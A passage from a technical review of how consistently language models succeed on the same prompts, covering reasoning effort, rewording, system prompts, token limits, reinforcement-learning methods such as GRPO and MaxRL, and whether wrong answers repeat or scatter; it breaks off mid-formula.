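Many current models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering. Kelly and colleagues ran each of the 18 models at its highest setting and at a low one. The table shows the expected results of four runs on a single prompt, calculated from the published pass@4 and pass^4.

| Model | Effort | All four wrong | Mixed | All four right |
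|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | low | 2.1% | 7.2% | 90.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | highest | 2.1% | 0.4% | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | low | 13.6% | 15.0% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | highest | 5.5% | 5.3% | 89.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | low | 21.0% | 35.7% | 43.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | highest | 14.6% | 24.5% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | low | 2.4% | 1.6% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | highest | 2.1% | 2.3% | 95.6% |

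For Astra, extra reasoning removed nearly all the intermittent failures and left the share of consistent failures unchanged. For Sonnet and Luna, both kinds of failure became less common. Gemini 4 Neon was already very consistent at low effort and did not measurably improve. A small amount of reasoning can provide most of the benefit, as it did for Gemini 3.6 Flash, whose family pass^4 was 8.0% with no reasoning tokens, 36.6% at low effort and 44.7% at high effort.

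Higher reasoning effort usually made correct answers easier to repeat on these tasks, perhaps because the model had room to check its work. This is evidence against the simplest version of Zhang and colleagues' explanation, in which a longer chain of reasoning gives the model more places to go wrong. If that were the main effect, correct answers should have become harder to repeat. The tasks are short, however. Astra used an average of only 204 reasoning tokens at its highest setting, so a problem that needs tens of thousands could behave differently. The figures also don't show whether the remaining wrong answers become more varied as reasoning gets longer.

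The effect of reasoning effort depended heavily on the type of task. When Kelly and colleagues lowered the effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, another Google model, its family pass^4 fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. High effort added an average of 28.5 points across the 18 models on tasks with strict constraints on the answer, but only 1.9 points on counting objects in images.

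A likely reason is that reasoning can catch a mistake in a procedure but can't recover a detail the model misread in the picture. An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. A second judge gave nearly the same share. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading what the prompt said.

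### Easy for people, hard for models

Before choosing the final prompts, Kelly and colleagues gave each of 315 candidate original prompts to four people, who worked without calculators or other tools. The researchers kept a prompt family only if at least three of the four people solved its original prompt. Among the originals that passed this and later checks, 90.8% of the human answers were correct.

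People and models found different kinds of prompts difficult. On the 315 candidates, people were least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic prompts (76%) and most accurate on vision prompts (84%). The order was reversed for the 18 models, which were tested on the 136 final originals and scored 98% on mathematical and algorithmic prompts and 83% on vision. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64. The models did no better on prompts that all four people solved (89% correct) than on those that three solved (93%).

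How hard these prompts are for people therefore does not explain which ones had low or intermediate success rates. Difficulty for the models could still explain it, because a picture that people read at a glance may be close to the limit of what a model can perceive. So using human ratings to judge whether a diffuse pattern comes from hard tasks can give the wrong answer.

The comparison also has no human equivalent of family pass^4, because each person attempted a prompt only once and nobody attempted the variants. Someone with an independent 9.2% chance of error on each attempt would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. Real people would probably do better on tasks they find trivial and worse on others. The study shows that models fail on tasks most people can do, but it doesn't show that people would do them more consistently.

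### One version of a task can fail while the others succeed

Models that failed one prompt usually didn't fail the others in the same family, although they should have if they lacked the necessary skill. Among the top 12 models, the correlation within families was only 0.09 to 0.20, where 0 means that failing one prompt gives no information about the others and 1 means that the family entirely determines the result.

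Depending on the model, 61% to 85% of the families with any failed run had failures on just one of the four prompts, and the model solved the other three on all six runs. Prompts that test the same skill can therefore fall in both peaks of the histogram.

The failures also clustered on particular variants, with different models often failing the same one. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Of the 108 runs on that variant, 78 failed, compared with 11 of 324 on the other three prompts combined. Some detail of that variant must have made it hard for many models, although Kelly and colleagues had checked that it followed the same logic as the others. Keeping only variants that some model had failed may have favored such details.

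The weak correlation also affects how to read one of the study's main conclusions, that the models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks. Kelly and colleagues base this on nearly every family having at least one success in 16 runs. But a model that always solves three prompts in a family and never solves the fourth also meets that standard, and retrying the fourth prompt would not help.

### Changed numbers

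The same effect appears in school mathematics, in a study with far more variants. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) turned GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, and generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine templates. It tested three relatively small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

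In one template, a juggler has a number of balls, some fraction of them are golf balls, and some fraction of the golf balls are blue. About 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures on this template occurred when the second fraction was 2/7. In one version, the model correctly found that there were 84 golf balls, then calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. On a template about sugar and water, 86% of the Qwen model's failures occurred when the ratio contained one cup of water, which led the model to convert cups into teaspoons unnecessarily. On a third template, 81% of Gemini's failures involved the number 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

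A benchmark with a single version of the juggling problem would probably give gpt-oss-20b a success rate close to 1. That result would be repeatable but would not reveal the 2/7. Kim and colleagues conclude that failures are systematic, not random, but their method favors this conclusion because they counted a version as failed only if a majority vote over several runs was wrong. With 16 votes, a version with a success rate of 0.9 would fail fewer than one time in 10,000, while a version with a success rate of 0.3 would nearly always fail if the wrong answers agreed. Voting therefore removes most intermittent failures from the count.

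Failures did concentrate more on particular values as they added votes. They also report that failures follow a less consistent pattern without voting, and that the concentration is weaker on templates where a model fails more often. On one template where Gemini failed 2.6% of the time, its errors were spread much more evenly over possible values. The evidence for systematic failure is therefore strongest where a model is already almost always right.

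### Changed wording

Changing the numbers in a problem can change the calculation, so rewording is a cleaner test of sensitivity to the prompt. Dalal, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM Inconsistency to Boost Pass@k Performance*, tested two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on programming and cybersecurity. For each model in each field, they chose one task that the model solved on some attempts but not all. The model then wrote 30 new versions with a different story, wording and notation but the same solution. In one programming problem, tiling a royal causeway became painting a spaceship. Experts checked the versions, and the researchers excluded any that had become easier or harder.

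They ran each version 50 times. If wording made no difference, all versions would share one success rate, and the measured rates would differ only by chance. In all four cases, the measured rates were so spread out that chance alone would produce such a spread in fewer than one in 2,000 repetitions of the experiment.

A second test compared the effects of wording and help. On 25 versions of one programming problem, the average success rate was 60% without help, 68% with a one-sentence hint and 87% with a step-by-step guide. Some versions without help had higher success rates than others with it. Since Dalal and colleagues chose tasks with intermediate success rates for the main test, their results can't show how often rewording would make a model fail a prompt it had always solved.

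These results matter for the histogram because each success rate is measured on one fixed wording. Suppose a task has ten equivalent wordings, and a model always solves nine of them and never solves the tenth. Each wording has a success rate of 0 or 1, so the histogram is perfectly bimodal. A user who phrases the task differently each day will still see the model fail about one day in ten. The model will seem unreliable to that user, even though its result on each wording is always the same.

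The same effect can make retries more useful. If half the wordings of a task have a success rate of 0.2 and half have 0.8, four attempts at one randomly chosen wording succeed at least once about 79% of the time. Choosing a new wording at random for each attempt raises this to about 94%, because the four attempts are no longer all made with the same, possibly bad, wording. Dalal and colleagues built an agent that works this way, and it solved more programming problems than repeated attempts at the original text. Like all uses of pass@k, the approach needs a reliable checker.

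### Changed system prompts

A system prompt is the instructions that a developer places before the user's message. In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the system prompt affects success. They had the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct write 16 system prompts, then ran the same model 128 times with each prompt on every question. The questions came from the 30 AIME 24 problems and the training set of IFBench, a benchmark that tests whether models follow precise instructions about the form of an answer.

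For one question, let $p_n$ be the success rate with system prompt *n*, out of *N* system prompts. With *M* runs for each, the expected variance of the measured rates is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\frac{\mathrm{mean}[\,p_n(1-p_n)\,]}{M} \;+\; \mathrm{Var}(p_n)$$

The first term comes from random variation between runs and the second from real differences between the system prompts. On IFBench the second term was much larger, so the choice of system prompt made a clear difference. On AIME 24 the first term was larger, and because *M* was 128, it can't exceed about 0.0018 on any question, a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. The choice of system prompt therefore usually changed the success rate on an AIME question by only a few points.

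This is evidence that, at least for this model, intermediate success rates on AIME don't come mainly from an unlucky choice of instructions. With different instructions, it would still solve many of those problems only some of the time. On IFBench too, the luck of a single run could still matter more than the system prompt, because the first term measures only the luck left after averaging 128 runs.

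Some AIME questions were more sensitive to the system prompt than others. When Gao and colleagues searched for the best system prompt for one question at a time, the success rate improved most on the questions where it had varied most between prompts. Searching for one prompt for all 30 questions produced no improvement, because instructions that helped on one question often hurt on another. An average score can therefore stay the same while success rates rise on some questions and fall on others.

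### Token budgets

A limit on the length of the answer adds a third possible result to right and wrong. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, treat these as separate outcomes. Most evaluations count unfinished answers as wrong, so the success rate with a budget of *B* tokens is

$$p(B) = \Pr(\text{finished within } B)\times\Pr(\text{correct}\mid\text{finished within } B)$$

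A model's success rate on a prompt can differ at every token budget. One of their examples asks for the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97. In three runs, Qwen3-8B found it after 1,478 tokens, gave the wrong answer 353 after 3,032 tokens, and was still calculating when it reached the limit of 4,096. A limit of 1,024 tokens would have cut off all three runs, and the prompt would have looked like a consistent failure. With a limit of 2,048, one run in three would have succeeded. As the budget grows, a prompt can move from 0 through the middle of the histogram towards its final success rate.

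Jiang and colleagues ran ten model configurations ten times on each of 2,787 problems from MATH, at temperature 0.7. They calculated how many answers would have been finished and correct at smaller budgets. The table gives the average over the ten configurations on the 1,387 problems they set aside for evaluation.

| Token budget | pass@5 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 9.1% | 10.5% |
| 512 | 48.3% | 51.4% |
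| 1,024 | 81.2% | 83.8% |
| 2,048 | 92.0% | 93.8% |
| 4,096 | 94.4% | 95.8% |

With a limit of 512 tokens, going from five attempts to ten raised the chance of at least one success by only 3 percentage points, while doubling the limit and keeping five attempts raised it by 33. Nearly half of all model-problem pairs failed all ten attempts at 512 tokens, compared with only about 4% at 4,096. Most of the peak near 0 at 512 tokens therefore came from the token limit, not from problems the models couldn't solve.

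This concentration of failures also made the results of retries hard to predict. Jiang and colleagues estimated a single success rate for each problem from its text and used it to calculate pass@10. At 512 tokens, this predicted 90.1%, but the measured value was 51.4%. When they let the true rates vary around each estimate according to a Beta distribution, the prediction fell to 52.1%.

The limit can affect two models with nearly the same score very differently. On the evaluation problems, Qwen3.5-9B was correct on 88.2% of runs and Qwen3-14B on 87.3%, but about 83% of Qwen3.5-9B's failures were unfinished answers, compared with 7% of Qwen3-14B's. Raising the limit might turn many of Qwen3.5-9B's failures into successes, although the records don't show how its unfinished answers would have ended. It could do little for Qwen3-14B, whose failures were usually finished answers that were wrong.

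Higher reasoning effort lengthens answers, so more of them can reach the output limit. In Humanity's First Exam, Claude Haiku 5.5 at its highest setting used an average of about 13,000 reasoning tokens and reached the limit on 2.0% of runs. Those runs were spread across 14.7% of the families, and a single unfinished answer prevents a family from having a perfect success rate.

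## How reinforcement learning changes the distribution

Unlike the experiments with temperature, effort and wording, reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs. It can empty the middle of the histogram by making the model reliably solve problems it used to solve only some of the time, but it can also make the model consistently fail problems it used to solve occasionally.

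### Scoring each answer against its group

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answers, for example by comparing a final number with an answer key. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used method of this kind. It treats each prompt as follows:

1. The model answers the prompt several times, with random sampling.
2. The program gives each answer a reward *r* of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
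3. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation *s*. The result is the answer's advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \bar r)/s$.
4. The software adjusts the parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

If one answer in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is +2.47 and each wrong answer gets −0.35. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

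If a prompt has success rate *p*, the chance that *G* runs all succeed or all fail, and so give no training signal, is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For eight runs, this is 0.8% at *p* = 0.5, 66% at *p* = 0.95 or 0.05, and 92% at *p* = 0.01. Prompts in the middle of the histogram therefore provide most of the training signal. As the model learns to solve them, their success rates move towards 1 and they provide less. A prompt with *p* = 0 never provides any, so its success rate can rise only through what the model learns from other prompts.

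### How often groups give no signal

Koyluoglu's *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) measured how common these groups are on 37,970 competition-style mathematics problems. Before training, the small open model Qwen3-1.7B failed all eight runs on 34.3% of the problems and passed all eight on 17.1%, so about half the problems would have given no signal. If success rates had been spread evenly between 0 and 1, that share would have been 22%.

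A Beta distribution fitted to counts from Qwen3-4B is strongly U-shaped (*a* = 0.32, *b* = 0.30), with a between-prompt share of 0.61. The table compares the no-signal shares this fit predicts with those measured while the smaller Qwen3-1.7B trained on randomly chosen problems.

| Runs per prompt | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted no-signal groups | 65.0% | 52.3% | 42.0% | 33.8% |
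| Measured no-signal groups | 61.8% | 47.5% | 37.1% | 30.7% |

Doubling the number of runs removes only about a fifth of the no-signal groups because many prompts have success rates extremely close to 0 or 1, which is also why results improve slowly with retries. The close match is weaker evidence about the exact shape of the distribution, because the two rows come from different models. For groups of eight, the fit predicts 27% all right and 25% all wrong, while the smaller model started with 17% and 34%.

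Koyluoglu removed between 55% and 96% of the no-signal groups, depending on the batch settings, by choosing prompts before the model answered them. The method sorts prompts into nine bins by how many of eight initial runs were correct, and keeps an estimate of how much the rewards in each bin vary. It samples more often from bins with high estimates, but occasionally tries bins whose estimates are uncertain. With eight prompts per step and eight runs each, 89% of the chosen prompts came from the bins with three, four or five initial successes.

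Training on randomly chosen prompts did not make the histogram visibly more bimodal. With eight runs per prompt, the no-signal share stayed at about half for 1,000 steps. Over the first 500 steps, prompts the model had initially solved seven times out of eight gave less varied results, as it began to solve them every time. Those it had initially solved twice gave slightly more varied results, so prompts were moving up into the middle of the histogram as well as out of it. The model trained on each problem only 0.2 times on average, so these results mostly describe problems it had not practiced.

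### Giving more weight to rare successes

Much longer training on the same problems can have a very different effect, which depends on what the method maximizes. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces MaxRL and compares it with GRPO and RLOO. RLOO is also a group-based method, but it does not divide by the standard deviation.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average of *p*. MaxRL approximately maximizes the average of log *p*, which has the expansion

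$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

Each $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that *k* runs all fail, or one minus pass@k for that prompt. Raising log *p* therefore raises the sum of pass@1, half of pass@2, a third of pass@3, and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. MaxRL includes roughly as many terms as there are runs in the group. In practice, MaxRL divides by the group's average reward, where GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

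The difference also shows in how much weight each method gives to a small increase in one prompt's *p*. The table lists these weights, assuming large groups for GRPO and 128 runs for MaxRL.

| Method | Weight | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| MaxRL | about $(1-(1-p)^{128})/p$ | 72 | 2 | 1 |

A change in the model also has less effect on *p* when *p* is near 0 or 1. Suppose each prompt had its own parameter, equal to its log-odds of success. A small change in that parameter would change *p* in proportion to *p*(1−*p*). Under RLOO, the gradient for a prompt with *p* = 0.5 would then be about 25 times as large as for one with *p* = 0.01, and under GRPO about five times as large. Under MaxRL, the prompt with *p* = 0.01 would have the larger gradient.

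The main comparison used a small model, SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, trained for about 50 epochs on the GSM8K training problems, with 128 runs per problem in each epoch. GRPO and RLOO drove the success rates on most training problems to 0 or 1. MaxRL kept a broad spread of success rates and gradually moved it upwards. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* suggests that GRPO's high weight on very easy prompts may contribute to the clustering at 0 and 1. But RLOO produced the same pattern without that extra weight, so the weighting cannot be the whole explanation.

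The published histograms use bins whose width doubles from one to the next, with separate bins for prompts that always fail or always succeed. Success rates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 can each fall in a different bin, so a broad spread on this scale can include many prompts with success rates close to 0.

Results on problems outside the training set also point to a real difference. The table includes a second experiment, in which a tiny 3-million-parameter model learned to find paths through mazes. The last column uses 1,024 attempts for GSM8K and 256 for the mazes.

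| Test | Method | pass@1 | pass@16 | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GRPO | 29.3% | 40.1% | 48.8% |
| GSM8K | RLOO | 27.5% | 38.8% | 48.5% |
| GSM8K | MaxRL | 33.2% | 60.3% | 83.4% |
| Mazes | GRPO | 39.6% | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| Mazes | MaxRL | 84.4% | 92.2% | 94.3% |

After GRPO training, the maze model solved 43% of the test mazes at least once, and on those it succeeded in about 92% of attempts. It failed all 256 attempts on each of the other mazes. The distribution of success rates is almost perfectly bimodal, so the model is very "stable" as Zhang and colleagues define the word, even though most of its attempts fail. Repeated practice on the same mazes cannot explain this result, because the training set contained a million different mazes and training was too short to use them all.

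On GSM8K, the GRPO model gained about 20 points from 1,023 extra attempts, and the MaxRL model gained 50. The evaluation may have overstated the number of consistent failures because it sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and excluded the least likely tokens at each step, which can make a rare correct answer impossible to reach.

### Weighting prompts by their place in the distribution

MaxRL's weight depends only on a prompt's own success rate. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CurveRL*, argue that it should also depend on the rates of other prompts. Early in training, most rates are close to 0, so a rule based on *p* alone barely distinguishes a prompt the model is about to learn from one that is far too hard. Their weight is

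$$w(p) = \frac{f(p)}{F(p)}$$

where *F*(*p*) is the share of recent prompts with a success rate of at most *p*, and *f*(*p*) is the density of prompts at that rate. A prompt gets a high weight if few others are harder and many have a similar success rate. If the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the weight is 1/*p*, which is the weight MaxRL approaches as the number of runs grows.

Sun and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, on about 53,000 mathematics problems. The table gives averages over five other mathematics benchmarks.

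| | 1.7B pass@1 | 1.7B pass@64 | 4B pass@1 | 4B pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.5% | 33.8% | 16.5% | 41.4% |
| GRPO | 16.1% | 32.6% | 25.1% | 43.7% |
| MaxRL | 16.9% | 37.7% | 26.4% | 48.7% |
| CurveRL | 17.1% | 39.9% | 26.7% | 53.4% |

For each model size, the three methods reached nearly the same pass@1, but their pass@64 differed by 7 to 10 points. Training methods with similar average scores can therefore produce quite different distributions of success rates. GRPO lowered pass@64 slightly for the smaller model and raised it for the larger one, so rare successes are not always lost.

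On the two benchmarks where the researchers broke down the results, CurveRL also left fewer prompts unsolved after 2,048 runs and produced more prompts with success rates between 0.5 and 1. When prompts move up into the middle of the histogram, it becomes more diffuse even though the model has improved. The researchers also plot how success rates changed during training, but they leave out every prompt whose group of answers was all right or all wrong, so the plot can't show whether the two ends of the distribution grew.

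### How training can lose a rare correct answer

A model can become more accurate on its first attempt while solving fewer problems over many attempts. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calls this pass@k inversion and explains it with a simplified model. In it, the language model's answers to each prompt come from two modes, one that is always correct and has probability *w*, and one that is always wrong.

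Training on the exact probabilities would strengthen the correct mode however rare it was. Real training samples only a few runs at a time. With *w* = 0.01 and groups of eight, 92% of groups contain no correct answer. All the advantages in these groups are zero, so they do not directly reinforce the wrong answer. But updates from other prompts change the same parameters and make the model's answers less varied. The rare correct mode may disappear before training has sampled it often enough to reinforce it.

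In the idealized version, training sends *p* to 1 if *w* is above some threshold and to 0 if it is below. Suppose one prompt starts at *p* = 0.4 and another at 0.02, and the threshold lies between them. Their average pass@1 rises from 0.21 to 0.50. Before training, 256 attempts would almost certainly solve both prompts, but afterwards they solve only one, so pass@256 falls from nearly 1 to 0.50. The second prompt's pass@1 falls by only 2 points, which is why the loss can go unnoticed in a headline score.

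Zhou tested the account by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. Averaged over three training runs, pass@1 on test problems rose from 10.2% to 25.1% and pass@64 rose from 57.8% to 60.8%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. The drop in pass@256 is about as large as the usual difference between training runs, so the combination of higher pass@1 and lower pass@256 is weak evidence for the account.

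The stronger evidence comes from a separate analysis of 3,000 prompts. It looked at "boundary" prompts, which the original model solved less than 10% of the time but had more than a 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts. On these prompts, pass@256 fell by 39 points after training. The size of the loss is uncertain, however, because the published counts are hard to reconcile: 654 boundary prompts that the trained model no longer solved, but only 201 unsolved prompts of this sort across all categories. A prompt with a success rate of about 1% could also fail 256 times in a row, so such a run does not prove that *p* has reached 0.

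An altered training method largely prevented the loss. When the original model had failed all eight initial runs on a prompt, the method ignored the rewards for that prompt and penalized the model for moving away from its original behavior. Pass@256 then rose to 73.0% and pass@1 to 29.0%. In a single run of ordinary GRPO, pass@1 was the same after 300 steps as after 1,000, but pass@256 was about 2 points higher at 300. This suggests that some of the loss came late in training, without any gain in accuracy.

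### Moving probability from wrong answers to right ones

Training can also correct errors the model made repeatedly. Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, trained Qwen3-0.6B for 100 steps with a form of GRPO and tested it on 512 held-out mathematics problems. They used 32 answers per problem from the original model to identify its most common answer, and a separate 32 to measure its behavior.

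On 121 problems, the original model's most common answer was wrong, but the correct answer appeared at least once. After training, the wrong answer's share of runs on these problems fell from 28% to 11%, and accuracy rose by 49.9 points. If training had simply amplified whatever the model already preferred, the wrong answer should have become more common.

Lin and colleagues then trained another copy without the answer key. They rewarded it for matching the original model's most common answer to each training problem, and that answer was correct about 63% of the time. The last row of the table covers 82 held-out problems on which none of the first 32 answers was correct.

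| | Original model | Trained on correct answers | Trained on majority votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 42.8% | 75.3% | 59.7% |
| Change in pass@32 | – | +7.4 points | −4.9 points |
| Original wrong answer, 121 problems | 28% | 11% | 30% |
| Original wrong answer, 82 problems | 22% | 13% | 36% |

Training on majority votes raised the average score by 17 points, but on the hardest problems it also made the original model's most common wrong answers more frequent. The average score was even higher at step 40, before the model became more consistent in its wrong answers. The model's average uncertainty about the next token hardly changed, because only a few tokens determine the final answer and thousands of routine tokens dilute their effect on the average.

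Training on correct answers also made errors less likely to ruin a solution. The researchers changed one digit in 193 partly finished solutions and let the model continue. The original model reached the correct answer 8.8% of the time, and the trained model did so 43% to 53% of the time, depending on the training run. Adjusting the original model's parameters to make its answers longer, without any rewards, raised its recovery rate to at most 17.9%. Training could plausibly raise an intermediate success rate this way, because the model may still make mistakes on some attempts but correct them more often.

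Much of the measured improvement came from a change in behavior that a different prompt format could also produce. The training format inserted an empty block where the model would normally write its reasoning. On 250 harder problems in this format, training raised pass@1 from 25.8% to 62.9%. But the original model scored 61.4% when it was allowed to reason and had a larger token limit. Under those conditions, the trained model scored 68.6%. Pass@256 was 92.8% before training and 93.2% after, so training made the model more reliable but did not clearly increase the number of problems it could solve.

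This result does not rule out the losses that Zhou describes. The coverage and majority-vote tests used one training run of a very small model, and 100 steps may be too few for rare answers to disappear.

### What a bimodal histogram can hide after training

Suppose a model starts with *p* = 0.5 on 100 prompts. One training method raises *p* to 1 on all of them, while another raises it to 1 on 50 and lowers it to 0 on the other 50. Both remove every intermittent failure, but the second leaves the average score unchanged and makes retries useless on half the prompts. A more bimodal histogram after training therefore doesn't by itself show that the model reasons better. An analyst also has to check which prompts moved to which end.

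Measuring how training changes per-prompt success rates takes many runs per prompt. On 500 held-out problems with 16 runs each, Koyluoglu found that after ordinary GRPO training, the model solved about 36 problems for the first time and no longer solved 26. But two training runs with the same settings differed by about 32 problems, so most of these changes were probably due to chance. A prompt that fails all 16 runs could still have a success rate as high as 17% (the usual 95% bound).

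Changes at the upper end were easier to interpret. Training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it already solved in most runs. About 16 problems rose to 16 successes in 16 runs, most of them from 12 to 15. With the method that favored prompts with varied results, about 21 problems did so, but its pass@16 was about the same as that of ordinary GRPO.

The clearest polarization appears in models with 3 million and 360 million parameters, and the full GSM8K histograms cover only problems that the model was trained on. Almost all the other evidence comes from mathematics and models with at most 8 billion parameters. Commercial models are much larger and are trained on more varied tasks. Kelly and colleagues used short prompts that are easy for people, and GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining errors on them were mostly consistent failures. Outsiders cannot tell whether training made those failures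 consistent or the model could never do those tasks without seeing its success rates on the same prompts before and after training.

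## Whether the wrong answers repeat or scatter

A success rate measures how often a model is right but doesn't show what its wrong answers were. A model that fails a prompt on every run may give the same wrong answer each time or a different one. Suppose the correct answer to each of three arithmetic prompts is 12.

| Prompt | The model's answers | Success rate | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
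| Fixed error | 15 every time | 0 | 100% |
| Scattered errors | A different wrong number every time | 0 | 0% |
| Mostly right | 12 on 70% of runs, otherwise a different wrong number each time | 0.7 | 49% |

A histogram of success rates puts the fixed-error and scattered-error prompts in the same bar at 0, although the model is stable only on the fixed-error prompt. Its answers are least predictable on the scattered-error prompt, yet Zhang and colleagues' definition would count that prompt towards "stable behavior".

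The answer format affects where random guessing appears in a histogram of success rates. On yes-or-no questions, guessing produces success rates near 0.5. When the answer could be any number, as in open-ended mathematics, guesses add to the peak at 0 and make the histogram look more bimodal.

Someone without the answer key would also see the three prompts differently. They would have clear reason to distrust ten different numbers from ten runs, but ten answers of 15 would look trustworthy, and majority voting would return 15 unanimously.

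### How often models repeat a mistake

Models' wrong answers sometimes repeat and sometimes scatter, and the mix depends on the task. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared results from several people who ran the same questions separately. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every runner on 28% of the distinct cases and for at least one runner on 50%. On AIME competition problems, confident errors often had no single stable wrong answer, and in many cases the software could not read an answer.

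The format probably explains some of this contrast. A GPQA question has only three wrong options, so two random wrong choices would match a third of the time. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so two random wrong answers would almost never match.

A model can repeat the same wrong answer far more often than chance would predict, even when it writes its answer freely. *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) studied models that read text from screenshots. When a Qwen3-VL reader with 4 billion parameters misread the same piece of text in two episodes, it wrote the same wrong text in 98.9% of cases, compared with 45.6% in a control with independent errors. Qwen3-VL readers also kept misreading the same screen elements at temperature 0.7. InternVL3-8B, a reader from another model family, exceeded its control by a much smaller margin.

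The repeat rate also depends on how researchers count repeats. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) takes 24 independent answers per problem and counts a wrong answer as a repeat if it matches any earlier wrong answer. If a model always fails and chooses at random among three wrong answers, about 21 of its 24 answers (88%) would count as repeats, although any two answers would match only a third of the time. A high repeat rate can therefore mean that the model makes a few different mistakes on a problem, not that it always makes the same one.

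Models appear to return to the same answer more reliably when their reasoning is correct than when it is wrong. In an experiment described in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Iwase and colleagues (2026) cut off reasoning models' solutions partway and had the models write the rest again. The models repeated their original answer more often when it was correct in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The repeat rate's ability to distinguish right from wrong answers on a given problem ranged from barely better than chance to moderate (0.54 to 0.80, where 0.5 is chance).

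On multiple-choice questions, a model that repeats a wrong answer may also be favoring its letter rather than its content. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini 50 times on each of 48 GPQA questions, with the options in their original order and in two shuffled orders. The answers were sensitive to the options' positions, and GPT-4.1 mini chose option D too rarely, whatever its content.

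*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) found that wrong answers that repeat when the options stay in a fixed order can scatter when the order changes. It gave a model called Jev each multiple-choice question eight times with the options reordered. Jev failed 1,079 questions at least once and chose 1,676 distinct wrong options on them, about 1.6 per question. A histogram made with one fixed order could show many of these questions as consistent failures with a single repeated error.

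### Agreement as a sign of a wrong answer key

If a model repeatedly gives the same answer to a problem and the benchmark counts it as wrong, the error may be in the benchmark. A hard problem usually has several routes to its correct answer, while mistakes can lead to many different answers. Zhang and colleagues used this idea to look for errors in GSM8K.

To measure agreement, they grouped Llama 70B's 50 responses to each prompt by meaning and calculated

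$$S = \sum_c q_c \log q_c$$

where $q_c$ is the share of responses in group *c*. *S* is 0 if all the responses mean the same thing, and it becomes more negative as they spread out. Counting the groups would be less informative. With eight responses in two groups, a split of seven to one gives −0.38 and an even split gives −0.69, although the number of groups is the same.

The 18 suspicious prompts described earlier were selected for having a measured success rate of at most 0.1 and *S* of at least −0.8. Eight of them (44.4%) were mislabelled or ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues estimate that about 5% of GSM8K prompts are faulty, so faulty prompts were roughly nine times as common among the 18 as in the whole dataset. But 5% of the 1,319 prompts would be about 66, so the filter caught only around an eighth of the faulty ones.

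One of the ambiguous prompts asks how many seats Alex needs for an event. She emails 100 people, who each bring two friends, and calls 10 friends, eight of whom bring spouses. This makes 318 guests, but the answer key has 319 because it includes a seat for Alex. A model that does the arithmetic correctly every time will still have a success rate of zero if it always leaves Alex out, and an intermediate one if it includes her on only some runs.

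Agreement alone cannot show that an answer key is wrong, because 10 of the 18 flagged prompts had no error in the key. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method's precision is limited and suggest using several models and better measures of meaning. Several models could still share a mistake, so a person has to check the flagged prompts.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a standard statistical method to separate repeated errors from variable ones. Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct answer, and variance is the spread of individual answers around the average:

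$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. For a set of questions, it is the total variance divided by the total error. A value of 0 means that every error is consistent, and a value of 1 means that all the error comes from variance.

An answer such as "B" is not a number, so the method represents it as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others. Averaging these lists over many runs gives the probability $q_c$ of each answer *c*. With squared distances, a version called the Brier score, the split for a prompt with success rate *p* is

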